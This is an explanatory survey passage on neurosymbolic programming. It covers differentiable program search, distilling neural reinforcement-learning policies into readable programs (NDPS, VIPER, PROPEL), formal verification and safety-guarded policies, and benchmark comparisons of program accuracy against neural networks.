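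Here *f*ₖ(*x*) is the result of using rule *k*, and *w*ₖ is an adjustable number for that rule. The fraction, known as a softmax, turns these numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose `DistAffine` has a share of 0.7 and returns 2, while `AccAffine` has a share of 0.3 and returns −1. The blank then outputs 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. If a higher output would reduce the error, gradient descent raises the share of `DistAffine`. Gradient descent alternates between adjusting these shares on 40 per cent of the training data and adjusting the programs' ordinary parameters on the other 60 per cent.

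A model containing every program would be enormous. One way Cui and Zhu shrink it is by letting alternatives share their parts. For example, only one of `add` and `if` will be kept, so the same candidates can fill the second blank in both. With *K* rules, at most η blanks per rule and a depth of *D*, sharing cuts the size of the model from the order of (*K*η)^(*D*+1) to η^(*D*+1). Their grammar has ten kinds of expression with at most three blanks each, so at a depth of four the first formula gives 24.3 million and the second gives 243.

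dPads also grows the model in stages. It starts with two levels of grammar and puts neural networks in the blanks at the bottom. After training, it keeps the two rules with the largest shares for each blank and expands those rules by two more levels. In tests on four datasets, dPads failed to finish within 24 hours on two of them without sharing, and ran out of memory on one without staged growth.

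The trained model is still a blend, and the rule with the largest share may not belong to the best single program. The rules train together and adapt to one another, and some gain a large share early only because they learn fast. dPads therefore finishes with an A* search over the surviving rules. The search takes the topmost blank that still has two candidates, retrains the model once with each, and repeats until one program remains. When Cui and Zhu skipped the search and kept only the rule with the largest share at every blank, the F1 score for sniffing fell from 0.46 to 0.27.

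On the sniffing data, dPads took 148 minutes on average and NEAR's A* version took 165. On the basketball data, they took 175 and 553 minutes, but dPads was slower on the fruit fly data. dPads has a guarantee like NEAR's, but only for programs that survive the pruning. If pruning removes one of the best program's rules early, the final search cannot restore it.

*DiPRL* (2026) applies relaxation to policies and removes the extra stage at the end. It starts from an earlier method, π-PRL, in which the policy mixes the actions of many architectures, and adds a penalty on the mixture's entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the mixture is split. An even split between two architectures has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99-to-1 split has only 0.08 bits. The penalty, whose strength adjusts automatically, pushes the mixture towards a single program during training. This avoids a sudden switch from a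 blend to a program after training. However, low entropy shows only that training has settled on one program, which may not be the best one.

### Copying a neural policy

Learning a policy is harder than learning to label data, because a single reward, such as the one for a lap of a racetrack, depends on thousands of decisions. A small edit to a driving program can also change its reward erratically, so a search that edits programs one step at a time gets little guidance. However, neural policies can learn by gradient descent, and imitating a good driver is easier than discovering how to drive. Distillation therefore trains a network first and then fits a program to its decisions.

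Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called NDPS (neurally directed program search). They tested it in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. A person first writes a sketch, which is a restricted grammar for the kind of program wanted. Their sketch allows programs that switch between PID controllers, a standard tool of control engineering. A PID controller calculates its output from the current gap between a reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and the rate of change. The method then runs as follows:

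1. Reinforcement learning trains a neural policy. The network drives a lap, and the system records each situation and the network's action.
2. The system generates short programs from the sketch and fits their constants so that they imitate the recorded actions. It tries the closest imitators on the track and keeps the one with the highest reward.
3. That program drives a lap. The system looks up what the network would have done in each situation the program met, and adds these pairs to the records.
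4. Among programs with a similar structure, the system picks the one closest to the network on the enlarged records.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the reward stops rising.

Step 3 is needed because an imperfect copy gets into situations the original never encountered. If the program drifts towards a wall, records of the network's clean laps don't show how to recover. When Verma and colleagues left out either this step or the sketch, NDPS searched for its full twelve-hour limit without finding a program that could complete a lap. Without a network to imitate, the method succeeded only on the easier of two tracks, with laps that took twice as long.

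One of the programs they found controls acceleration. Rewritten for readability, it is:

```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97·(0.44 − RPM) + 0.01·sum(0.44 − RPM) + 48.79·(previous RPM − RPM)
else 3.97·(0.40 − RPM) + 0.01·sum(0.40 − RPM) + 48.79·(previous RPM − RPM)
```

`TrackPos` is the car's distance from the centre line, `RPM` is the engine speed, and each sum covers the last five readings. The program uses only these two of the 29 available sensors. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.40, the first branch gives 3.97 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.20, or about 0.16, and the second gives 0. The program therefore sets a slightly higher target engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track.

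### Which mistakes matter

An earlier algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, introduced the idea of collecting the learner's own situations and asking the teacher about them. DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher equally. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama show in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) that this can favour the wrong policy.

In their example, a game lasts *T* steps and the learner can express only two policies, "always go left" and "always go right". "Always go left" agrees with the teacher on all but roughly one step in *T*, but loses the entire reward because of that one mistake. "Always go right" disagrees with the teacher on a fixed share of the steps and still earns within one point of the teacher's *T*. In a game of 30 steps, "always go left" would earn 0 despite imitating the teacher more closely, while "always go right"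 would earn more than 29.

Their method, VIPER, learns decision trees and gives each situation a weight based on what is at stake:

$$\text{weight}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the teacher afterwards, and *V*(*s*) is the total from following the teacher throughout. Many reinforcement-learning methods already estimate *Q*. Suppose the teacher would earn 100 points from either a straight stretch of road or the edge of a cliff. The worst action leads to 98 points on the straight road and 0 at the cliff edge, so the weights are 100 − 98 = 2 and 100 − 0 = 100. VIPER therefore draws the cliff edge 50 times as often when it samples data for training the tree.

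This lets the tree use its branches for the decisions that matter most. Bastani and colleagues obtained trees about a tenth the size of DAgger's, and trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes played a version of the video game Pong perfectly. They also proved a performance bound for the weighting scheme, but the proof requires a type of error function that decision trees do not have, so VIPER itself is a heuristic. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance.

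The aims of this work differ. Bastani and colleagues wanted policies that software could verify, and these can be far larger than anything a person would want to read, such as a tree of nearly 1,000 nodes.

### When the language cannot express the network

Weighting the mistakes does not help if the DSL has no program that behaves like the network. Suppose a post stands in the middle of a road. The network steers fully left (−1) when it approaches from the left lane and fully right (+1) from the right lane, each half the time. The DSL allows only one constant steering value. A value of 0 has an average squared difference from the network of 1, while −1 has an average of (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. The best imitation is therefore 0, which drives straight into the post, even though −1 would avoid it.

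*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) uses the term "representation gap" for a learner's inability to express its teacher's policy. This gap reduces the learner's reward. According to *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), VIPER and a related method produce poor policies whenever a decision tree approximates the network poorly. A richer DSL would narrow the gap but enlarge the search, and it might make the programs harder to read.

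Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, try to keep the teacher close to what the language can express. Their method, PROPEL, starts from a program π and adds a small neural correction *f*, so that the combined policy is

$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

where λ controls the size of the correction. PROPEL holds the program fixed and improves the network by gradient descent on the reward. It then synthesises a new program that imitates the combined policy, using a loop like DAgger's. This second step is called projection, because it replaces a policy that may lie outside the language with the nearest one inside it. The next round begins with the new program and a fresh network. At the end, PROPEL returns the program alone.

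In the post example, suppose the current program steers slightly left from both lanes. Steering further left then improves the reward from either lane, and the language can express that change. A few rounds could lead to a program that always passes on the left. Training a network without regard to the program would not favor this solution.

Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how far PROPEL's programs fall short of the best program in the language. Averaged over *T* rounds, the extra cost is of the order of

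$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta$$

where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their systematic error, and ε the error of the projection step. More rounds shrink 1/*T*, while the errors from the other sources remain but do not pile up from round to round. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, meaning roughly that it has a single valley with no false bottoms. The post example violates this assumption, since passing on either side is better than anything in between.

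Even where the theorem applies, it compares PROPEL with the best program in the DSL rather than the best network. If every program in the DSL drives badly, PROPEL can satisfy the bound and still drive badly. A better search method would not help, because it can only find programs that the DSL can express.

### Growing the language

Some systems extend the language as they learn. DreamCoder, as Chaudhuri describes it, starts with basic operations and a set of training tasks. It solves some of the tasks, looks for code that several solutions share, and adds that code to a library as a new function. It also trains a neural network to guide later searches. The cycle then repeats with the larger library.

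In one example, one program replaces every full stop in a text with a hyphen, and another replaces every hyphen with a comma. DreamCoder removes the specific characters and keeps the shared part, a function that replaces any chosen character with any other. From tasks based on physics equations, it built functions for adding vectors and calculating dot products, then used them to solve harder tasks.

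A library makes long programs shorter, and there are far fewer short candidates than long ones. In the cut-down mouse grammar, 625 million architectures use 20 rules and only 2,240 use 10. If library functions cut a program from 20 rules to 10, the search becomes much smaller, even though each function adds an option at every blank where it fits.

Finding the shared code is itself a demanding search. DreamCoder rewrites its solutions in many equivalent forms to expose common structure that is not visible in the original code. A later system, Stitch, is several orders of magnitude faster. It searches directly for useful functions, starting with general patterns and filling in detail.

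Libraries can make programs easier or harder to read. A program that calls a dot-product function is easier to read than one that spells out the arithmetic, if the reader recognises the function. But a newly extracted function has no familiar name, so it can pose the same problem as the helper rule `p1` in the family example.

### Language models as proposers

A neural network can also guide a search by predicting which programs are likely to work. RobustFill, an early system, used a network to rank candidate programs based on example inputs and outputs. Such networks need many solved programming tasks to learn from, which Shah and colleagues did not have for mouse behaviour. Large language models partly remove this obstacle because they have already learned from huge amounts of public code.

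FunSearch is an evolutionary search in which a language model writes new programs based on those in a pool that have scored well. It runs each new program, scores the result and adds the best programs to the pool. Researchers have used it to find mathematical objects that prove a statement by example. The search can succeed even if most of what the model writes is nonsense, because only programs that score well stay in the pool.

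LaSR applies a similar loop to symbolic regression, the search for an equation that fits a set of measurements. It also has the language model describe what the successful equations have in common, and uses these descriptions to guide later proposals. The descriptions form a library written in words, unlike DreamCoder's library of code. According to Chaudhuri, LaSR discovered a new scaling law for language models, a formula that relates a model's performance to quantities such as its size.

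### Prompts as primitives

In FunSearch and LaSR, the language model helps to write the program but is not part of it. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* instead makes the model a component of the finished program. Its LLM-Symbolic Programs use a DSL with only three elements:

```
α ::= x | switch(α = y₁: α₁, ..., α = yₖ: αₖ) | LLM(x, s)
```

`x` is the input, such as a picture. `LLM(x, s)` calls a language model to classify the input according to a plain English instruction `s`, and `switch` selects the next step based on the answer. The resulting program is a decision tree with an instruction at each node.

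Learning starts at the top of the tree with all the training examples. A language model reads labeled examples and writes a rule for telling them apart, which becomes the node's instruction. The system applies the instruction, sends each example down the branch for its predicted label, and then extends the branch with the most errors. A branch that gets 10 of 100 examples wrong therefore takes priority over one that gets 8 of 20 wrong, despite having a lower error rate. The system develops several candidate trees in parallel to avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice.

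One test uses creatures from Palworld, a video game released after the training data for most models available at the time was collected. The model could not have learned the species in training, so it had to infer their distinguishing features from the pictures. A person who reads the instructions should also be able to identify the creatures.

The paper calls these components inherently interpretable because their instructions are in natural language. But as with the network that reads handwritten digits, the program's text does not show how the model reaches its answer at each node. Two language models could also run the same program and give different answers.

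### What still needs a hand-built language

Language models have taken over more of the work of writing candidate programs than of choosing among them. Chaudhuri, whose survey covers work up to 2024, writes that a model can in the best case produce a whole architecture and make an explicit search unnecessary. This works when the program resembles existing code. He considered generating entirely new architectures a hard open problem, although FunSearch and LaSR had shown that language models could help there too. Models have become much better at programming since then, so they can probably do more of this now. The methods still depend on running each candidate and scoring it against data.

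Hand-built languages are now optional for some tasks. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) used a language model to write ordinary Python programs that explain attention heads. LLM-Symbolic Programs need almost no grammar, because a new instruction can take the place of a new primitive. Yet *DiPRL*, also from 2026, still builds its policies from the rules of a domain-specific language. Relaxation needs a fixed set of choices to blend, and interval bounds need operations whose effect on a range of values is already known.

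Designing that language takes expertise, and Chaudhuri warns that an unnecessarily restrictive one can hurt performance. He suggests that language models might eventually help write the specifications too, as they already do by translating informal mathematics into formal statements. But the restrictions also help make the programs understandable. A person who has learned the few primitives of the mouse language can read any program written in it, whereas reading a Python program may require learning new functions or libraries.

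## What can be proved

Two of the gains claimed for neurosymbolic programming rest partly on mathematics. One is that learning takes fewer examples when the program is chosen from a small class. The other is that software can sometimes prove how a finished program behaves on every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose a language allows a finite number of programs, |*H*|, and at least one of them labels everything correctly. A learner receives *m* random examples and returns any program that labels them all correctly. That program may fit the examples only by luck.

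Call a program bad if its true error is above ε, for instance 5 per cent. A bad program gets one random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets *m* independent examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)^*m*, which is at most *e*^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad programs, and the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is no larger than the sum of their separate chances:

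$$P(\text{some bad program fits all } m \text{ examples}) \le |H|\,e^{-\epsilon m}$$

Let δ be the risk of failure the designer will accept. The right-hand side is at most δ whenever

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

There are 10⁸ programs of eight symbols with ten choices for each symbol, and ln 10⁸ is about 18.4. With ε and δ both at 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so *m* is (18.4 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 430. After 430 examples, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that every program that fits them all is right on at least 95 per cent of new cases.

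Giving each program six adjustable constants, each stored in 16 bits, multiplies the number of programs by 2⁹⁶ and raises the requirement to about 1,760 examples. Each extra constant adds 222 examples to the requirement, compared with 46 for each extra symbol in the program's structure.

The same formula gives about 10.6 million examples for a network with 48,000 weights of 16 bits each, the size of the network that Shah and colleagues compared with their mouse program. Using the formula to compare programs with networks is unfair to networks, because it gives a number of examples that is enough, and a learner may need far fewer. The formula covers even a learner that returns the worst candidate that fits the examples, whereas networks trained by gradient descent often do well on new cases with far fewer examples than weights.

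The derivation does not depend on readability. A class of 10⁸ unreadable functions would also need 430 examples, and a network with six 16-bit weights would need about 1,390, fewer than the programs with six constants. Under this bound, any small class needs few examples, provided the designer chooses the class before looking at the data.

The bound also assumes that the language contains a perfect program. The sniffing program was wrong on 13 per cent of frames, and nobody knows of a perfect one in that language. A standard variant of the bound drops this assumption, but it guarantees only that the program with the fewest training errors is nearly as good as the best program in the language. To come within five percentage points of the best of 10⁸ programs, with the same 95 per cent confidence, the learner needs about 17,700 examples. If the best program is wrong 40 per cent of the time,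 this guarantees an error rate of at most 45 per cent, and more data cannot bring the rate below 40 per cent.

Finally, the bound holds only if the examples are independent and come from the same source as the new cases. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a learner gets much less information from 430 frames of one recording of mice than from 430 frames of different recordings. A bound based on mice in one cage does not apply to mice in a different cage.

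### What PROPEL's theorem covers

Policies are harder to analyse because a policy's actions determine which situations it meets. PROPEL alternates between improving a neural correction and synthesising a new program, and a theorem bounds how far its programs can fall short of the best program in the language. The theorem assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, and it has several other conditions that affect what it means in practice.

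The proof limits the average loss of the programs from all the rounds, but PROPEL returns the program from the last round. A low average implies that at least one round produced a good program, but not necessarily the last round. The proof also needs the set of programs to be convex, meaning that any blend of two programs is also in the set, and few programming languages have this property. Verma and colleagues note that allowing policies that choose at random among several programs makes the set convex, but such a policy is harder to read than any one of its programs.

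A second theorem restates the limit in terms of the number of trial runs. It assumes a program's output changes smoothly with its parameters and that the agent explores by picking random actions from a finite list. Steering and acceleration in the racing experiments are continuous, so the theorem does not cover them. In the worst case, the noise in the gradient estimates also grows exponentially with the length of the task.

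Chaudhuri writes that PROPEL has "provably lower variance" than a purely neural policy and therefore needs fewer samples. The result behind this is a trade. If λ is the size of the neural correction, σ the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the error in fitting a program, and *L* a measure of how abruptly the slope of the cost can change, the extra cost after *T* rounds is of the order of

$$\lambda\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}+\epsilon} + \lambda^2 L^2$$

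A small correction reduces the effect of noise, and the last term is the systematic error it introduces. But the formula cannot hold for very small corrections. At λ = 0 the network has no influence and the program never improves, yet both terms are zero. The formula fails there because the short version of PROPEL's main theorem leaves out a term that appears in the detailed version. With the learning rate that Verma and colleagues choose, this term grows as the noise shrinks. The mathematics therefore supports reducing the noise somewhat, but it does not show that learning keeps getting faster as the correction gets smaller.

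### Checking a finished program

A test shows what a program does on one input, while formal verification covers every input in a range, usually by searching for a counterexample. The researcher writes the program and the forbidden behaviour as logical and arithmetic conditions, and a solver such as Z3 checks whether they can all be true at once. If they can, the solver returns an input that triggers the forbidden behaviour, and if they cannot, no input in the range does.

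The accelerator program that NDPS found for the racing simulator is short enough to show why proofs about programs can be easy. It multiplies three quantities based on engine speed by 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79, and its target engine speed is 0.44 in the middle of the track and 0.40 elsewhere. Verma and colleagues proved that if the recent changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next.

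A person can confirm this on paper. The command changes most if the whole 0.006 falls in the latest step, adding (3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79) × 0.006, or about 0.32. If the car also crosses into or out of the middle of the track at that moment, the target shifts by 0.04. The program applies the target once with the weight 3.97 and five times with the weight 0.01, so the shift adds 4.02 × 0.04, or about 0.16. The total is about 0.48.

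The proved limit may not ensure smooth driving, since the accelerator in the simulator runs from 0 to 1 and the limit allows a jump of almost half that range. Verma and colleagues also proved that the acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for reasonable sensor readings. They point out that this is of little use in the simulator, which already cuts off commands outside the permitted range.

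The researchers did not attempt the same proofs for the neural network that the program imitates. The network had three layers of 600 units, and the creators of Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time, had tested it on networks at most 300 units wide.

Bastani and colleagues proved more useful properties of VIPER's decision trees. Their clearest case is a toy version of Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The policy, a tree with 31 nodes, scored the maximum in all 50 test games. To prove that it never loses, they assumed a minimum vertical speed for the ball and set out to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies from the ball's new position, so a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length.

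Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it, a failure that did not appear in the 50 perfect games. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this by either adding a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region or making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the policy never loses. The original network handled this case correctly, but the researchers had no way to find out whether it failed in others.

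| Policy | Size | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes before repair | The player never loses | Under 5 seconds |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | The action stays the same for small changes around one chosen state | Under 3 seconds per state |
| Cart moving right with a pole on top | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart balancing a pole in place | 3 nodes, with a formula at each leaf | The pole returns to upright from a small region around it | 3.9 seconds |
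| Racing program from NDPS | Two controllers and one condition | Acceleration changes by less than 0.49 if engine speed is steady | Not given |
| Racing program from PROPEL | Two controllers and one condition | A smoothness property | 0.49 seconds |

The largest tree has the weakest guarantee. Bastani and colleagues had no mathematical model of how Atari Pong works, so they could not prove anything about winning. Instead, they proved that the policy is robust at five randomly chosen states, meaning that small changes to those states do not change its action. A robust policy can still play terribly, since a policy that never moves the paddle is perfectly robust.

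The cart results are also narrower than they sound. The proof for the moving cart covers only ten of the 200 steps in a full run and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For the balancing cart, the first tree earned the maximum reward but was unstable, as was the network it came from. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height, and neither policy brought it to rest. Getting a provable region of stability required training a new tree from a different teacher.

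### Guarding a network with a program

A policy that contains a neural network can also be provably safe, even if nobody can prove anything about the network. The method is to treat the network's output as arbitrary and check each action before the agent takes it. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, write such a policy as

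$$h(s) = \textbf{if } P^{\#}(s, f(s)) \subseteq \varphi \textbf{ then } f(s) \textbf{ else } g(s)$$

Here *f* is the neural network, *g* is a simple symbolic fallback program, and *s* is the current state. *P*^# gives every state that could follow an action under worst-case assumptions about the environment. The set φ is an inductive invariant of *g*, which means that φ includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and that an agent in φ that follows *g* stays in φ.

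For example, a robot moves along a straight track with a wall 10 metres from the start. At each step, the network may propose any move, and wind can push the robot up to half a metre either way. The fallback program moves the robot one metre back from the wall. φ is the set of positions up to 10 metres. Even from the 10-metre mark, the fallback leaves the robot at 9.5 metres at most, so φ is an invariant.

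If the robot is at 7 metres and the network proposes to advance by 2, the robot will end at 9.5 metres at worst, so it may go ahead. At 8 metres the same move could take it to 10.5, so the fallback takes over and the robot ends at 7.5 metres at most. Either way it is still inside φ, and the same argument applies to the next step. The proof doesn't depend on how the network chooses its moves, so it would hold even if the network produced random numbers.

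Chaudhuri gives a similar formula in his survey but describes *g* as the neural network and *f* as a short symbolic expression. Both works he cites for it reverse these roles. The difference matters because a neural fallback would take control, unchecked, whenever the symbolic action failed the safety check.

The other of those works is by Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. They start from a trained network and synthesise a program that imitates it and can be verified. For a network that balances a pendulum, they obtained a program with one line:

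```
return −12.05·angle − 5.87·angular velocity
```

To verify the program, the method looks for a polynomial that is positive on every unsafe state, is zero or negative on every starting state, and never increases as the pendulum moves under the program's control. Such a polynomial acts as a barrier the pendulum cannot cross. If the method finds no barrier, it tries again with a smaller set of starting states, then finds further programs for the states left over. The final fallback can therefore be several programs with conditions for switching between them.

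Zhu and colleagues then tightened the safety limits from 90 degrees to 30 without retraining the network. In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the unguarded network broke the new limits 41 times. There were no violations when the network was guarded by a new fallback program and invariant. The fallback overrode the network in 414 of the 5 million decisions, or about 0.008 per cent.

They also suggest that the one-line program helps a reader interpret the network. In the program, if the pendulum leans and swings to one side, the controller pushes hard towards the other. But the network made more than 99.99 per cent of the decisions in that experiment, and for those the program is a post-hoc explanation of the kind Rudin warns about. The safety proof does not depend on how well the program describes the network.

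Zhu and colleagues guard a network after training. Anderson and colleagues wanted safety during training as well, when an agent tries actions whose effects it does not know. Their system, REVEL, starts with a fallback program that a person has written and repeats three steps:

1. It makes a neural copy of the fallback program, and keeps the program and its invariant as a guard.
2. It improves the network by gradient descent. This leaves the guard unchanged, so the policy remains safe.
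3. It synthesises a new fallback program that imitates the improved policy as closely as it can while remaining provably safe.

The third step matters because an overcautious fallback interrupts the network often, and the network learns nothing from the fallback's actions. On four of ten control tasks, REVEL outperformed a version that kept its original fallback throughout. Two standard learning methods, one of them designed to learn safely, each broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten tasks. In a cruise-control task, the final policies from both methods crashed into the car ahead.

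### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a policy applies to a mathematical model of the world. Anderson and colleagues wrote the worst-case model for each task by hand and replaced curved functions with straight-line upper and lower bounds. Their method is sound as long as the real system stays within those bounds. Zhu and colleagues replaced some of the pendulum's equations with polynomial approximations, and Bastani and colleagues did the same for the balancing cart, so their proofs apply to the approximations.

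A guard also depends on the sensors that locate the agent. Suppose the robot's sensor reads 7 metres when the true position is 8. The check approves an advance of 2 metres because it calculates a worst-case position of 9.5 metres, and the robot can hit the wall. More generally, Marra and colleagues write that a guard's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment, and that allowing for uncertainty may require guarantees that hold only with a certain probability.

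Even with a perfect model, a researcher may prove the wrong thing. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks a system against its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether it does what people need. The solvers described here do only verification. Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues (2024) apply this distinction to neurosymbolic systems in *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations*.

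A controller can be proved safe and still be one that no engineer would want, as a toy example in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (Komendantskaya, 2025) shows. A neural network controls the speed of a car that follows another car, and the aim is to prove that the cars never collide. The proof requires the network to brake at full strength whenever the gap is longer than the braking distance. If the brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, the braking distance is 10² / (2 × 5), or 10 metres. A network that meets this requirement is safe, but it brakes hard even when the other car is a kilometre ahead.

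Anderson and colleagues warn that correct safety specifications are hard to write, and that non-expert users may feel safer than they should. Experiments would have to test whether people can reliably check a short specification, even though it may look easier to check than a long program.

A proof also does not show that anyone understands the program. A solver can check in less than three seconds how the 769-node Pong tree responds around a given state. But people cannot work through a tree that deep themselves, as *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes of VIPER's larger trees. Conversely, anyone can follow the one-line pendulum program, but they cannot tell from reading it whether it keeps the pendulum within 30 degrees.

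### Are readable policies quicker to verify?

Small programs should be easier to verify than large networks, and early comparisons seemed to show a wide gap. Bastani and colleagues also ran Reluplex on a neural network for the five Atari Pong states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that such times reflect the software used as much as the kind of policy, since one tool checks trees and another checks networks. The network in that test was also not the one the tree had imitated, and the method for trees gave a far more precise answer.

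Kohler and colleagues ran their own verification test as part of a larger study of ways to measure interpretability without human subjects. For each task, they generated 500 random questions like "is there a state in this range for which the policy chooses an action in that range?" They recorded the time only when the answer was no, because a no proves that the policy avoids those actions in those states. Verification time rose roughly exponentially as policies became larger or slower to run, the study's two stand-ins for being hard to interpret.

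However, every policy in this test was a tiny neural network with two layers of 2 to 16 units. The researchers left out trees to avoid the problem they had found in the earlier comparison. Their result therefore shows that small networks are quicker to verify than slightly larger ones, but not that programs or trees are quicker to verify than networks of similar ability. The random questions may also be easier or harder than the ones a safety engineer would ask.

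The time needed to find and verify a program depends heavily on the task, even among programs of the same form. REVEL's fallback programs are all sets of regions with a linear formula for each. Finding and verifying them took 56 seconds in total for cruise control, which has a simple safety property, and about seven hours for a task called noisy-road-2d. On the eight harder tasks, this work took 87 per cent of the training time on average. Verifying networks directly would have been worse in 2020. Anderson and colleagues report that the best tools failed to verify any of their networks within half an hour.

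Tools for networks have developed since then. Komendantskaya lists Marabou, αβ-CROWN and PyRAT, and describes how to combine their results with ordinary program proofs in three steps:

1. A network verifier proves a property of the network's raw numbers, such as "if the first input is above 0.4, the output is below −0.9".
2. A second proof shows that this implies the intended property in real units, after the conversions between sensor readings and the network's numbers.
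3. A third proof shows that the whole program is safe with any component that has this property.

As with guarded policies, the last step does not depend on which network the system uses. Here, though, someone has proved in advance that the network has the required property, so the system needs no fallback. Vehicle, a language built for this purpose, lets a programmer state the property once and passes each part of the work to a suitable tool. In 2025 it supported only one network verifier, Marabou, and one general proof system.

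The verifiers themselves can be wrong. Komendantskaya cites several works that found bugs or rounding errors that could make a verifier approve an unsafe network. An attacker could exploit such errors. One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Researchers have built such a checker for Marabou and proved the checker correct.

### If proofs become cheaper

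Proving things about ordinary software now takes much less effort than it used to. Experts spent 20 person-years on the proof for one operating-system kernel, seL4. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its language model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For some of them, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

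Someone still has to define "drives safely" for each vehicle and road before there is anything to prove. Language models may be able to help with that too, but a proof checker cannot verify that their definition matches what people want.

Easier proofs about learned programs would have a mixed effect on the case for readability. A proof checker works equally well on a program nobody can follow. If a language model can prove that a 10,000-line program is safe, designers have less reason to accept a weaker ten-line program because solvers can handle it. They would then need to justify the short program by its value to human readers.

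## Benchmark comparisons of accuracy and data needs

People may accept a readable program that is slightly less accurate than a neural network, but probably not one that is wrong several times as often. To compare accuracy, researchers usually train both on the same examples and test them on new examples from the same source. Some also shrink the training set to test the claim that programs need less data.

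### The cost in accuracy

Shah and colleagues compared NEAR's programs with a recurrent neural network on four tasks. Two use the mouse videos, one to find sniffs and the other to find frames where nothing of interest happens. The third is to sort recordings of two fruit flies into seven kinds of behaviour. The fourth is to work out from the positions of basketball players and the ball which attacker has the ball, or whether someone is passing it.

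A year later, Cui and Zhu ran dPads, NEAR and a recurrent network on three of these tasks and one other, recognising ten human actions from the positions of 25 points on the body. The table gives average F1 scores, with NEAR's taken from whichever of its two search methods did better.

| Task | NEAR, 2020 | Network, 2020 | NEAR, 2021 | dPads, 2021 | Network, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice: sniffing | 0.446 | 0.481 | 0.323 | 0.458 | 0.481 |
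| Mice: nothing of interest | 0.768 | 0.785 | – | – | – |
| Flies: seven behaviours | 0.892 | 0.964 | 0.828 | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Basketball: who has the ball | 0.918 | 0.950 | 0.940 | 0.945 | 0.980 |
| People: ten actions | – | – | 0.314 | 0.337 | 0.414 |

The network did best on every task, and the best programs trailed it by 2 to 8 points. When both scores are high, a gap of that size can mean a large relative difference in errors. On the fly data, dPads's programs mislabelled 14.7 per cent of recordings, four times the network's 3.6 per cent. On the basketball data, they were wrong three times as often as the network.

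Shah and colleagues report that their programs' F1 scores are at most 10 per cent below the neural network's. That holds for the better search method on each task, but on the sniffing task the A* version scored 0.369, 23 per cent below the network. Cui and Zhu describe one of their sniffing programs as only 0.006 behind the network, but that program was the best of five runs, while the network's score was an average.

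Part of the gap comes from the search rather than the programs' form. In the 2021 tests, dPads and NEAR searched the same language, but dPads found programs for recognizing sniffing that scored 13 points higher, so the language evidently contained better programs than NEAR had found. The interval method of Mell and colleagues could measure how much of the remaining gap is due to the language itself, because any program it returns is the best one in the language for the training data.

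The 2021 tests partly repeated the 2020 ones, and NEAR's sniffing score fell from 0.446 to 0.323. Larger training batches, which made the runs faster, do not explain the fall, since the original batch size gave only 0.328 and took over 18 hours. Shah and colleagues had warned that scores on this task vary a lot between runs and that repeating the runs is important.

dPads was also faster than NEAR's depth-first version, which took between 463 and 848 minutes per task. dPads never took more than 348.

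### How strong was the network?

The accuracy lost by using a readable program also depends on the quality of the network it is compared with. In both sets of tests, that was a small recurrent network with one layer. Shah and colleagues describe searching for good settings for the networks inside NEAR but list only one fixed group of settings for the competing network. If nobody tuned that network, the true loss is probably larger than the table shows.

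The basketball scores show how fragile such comparisons are. The network scored 0.950 in 2020. In 2021, after Cui and Zhu had rebuilt the dataset, it scored 0.980 with the same size and training settings. That change is about as large as the gap between program and network in either year.

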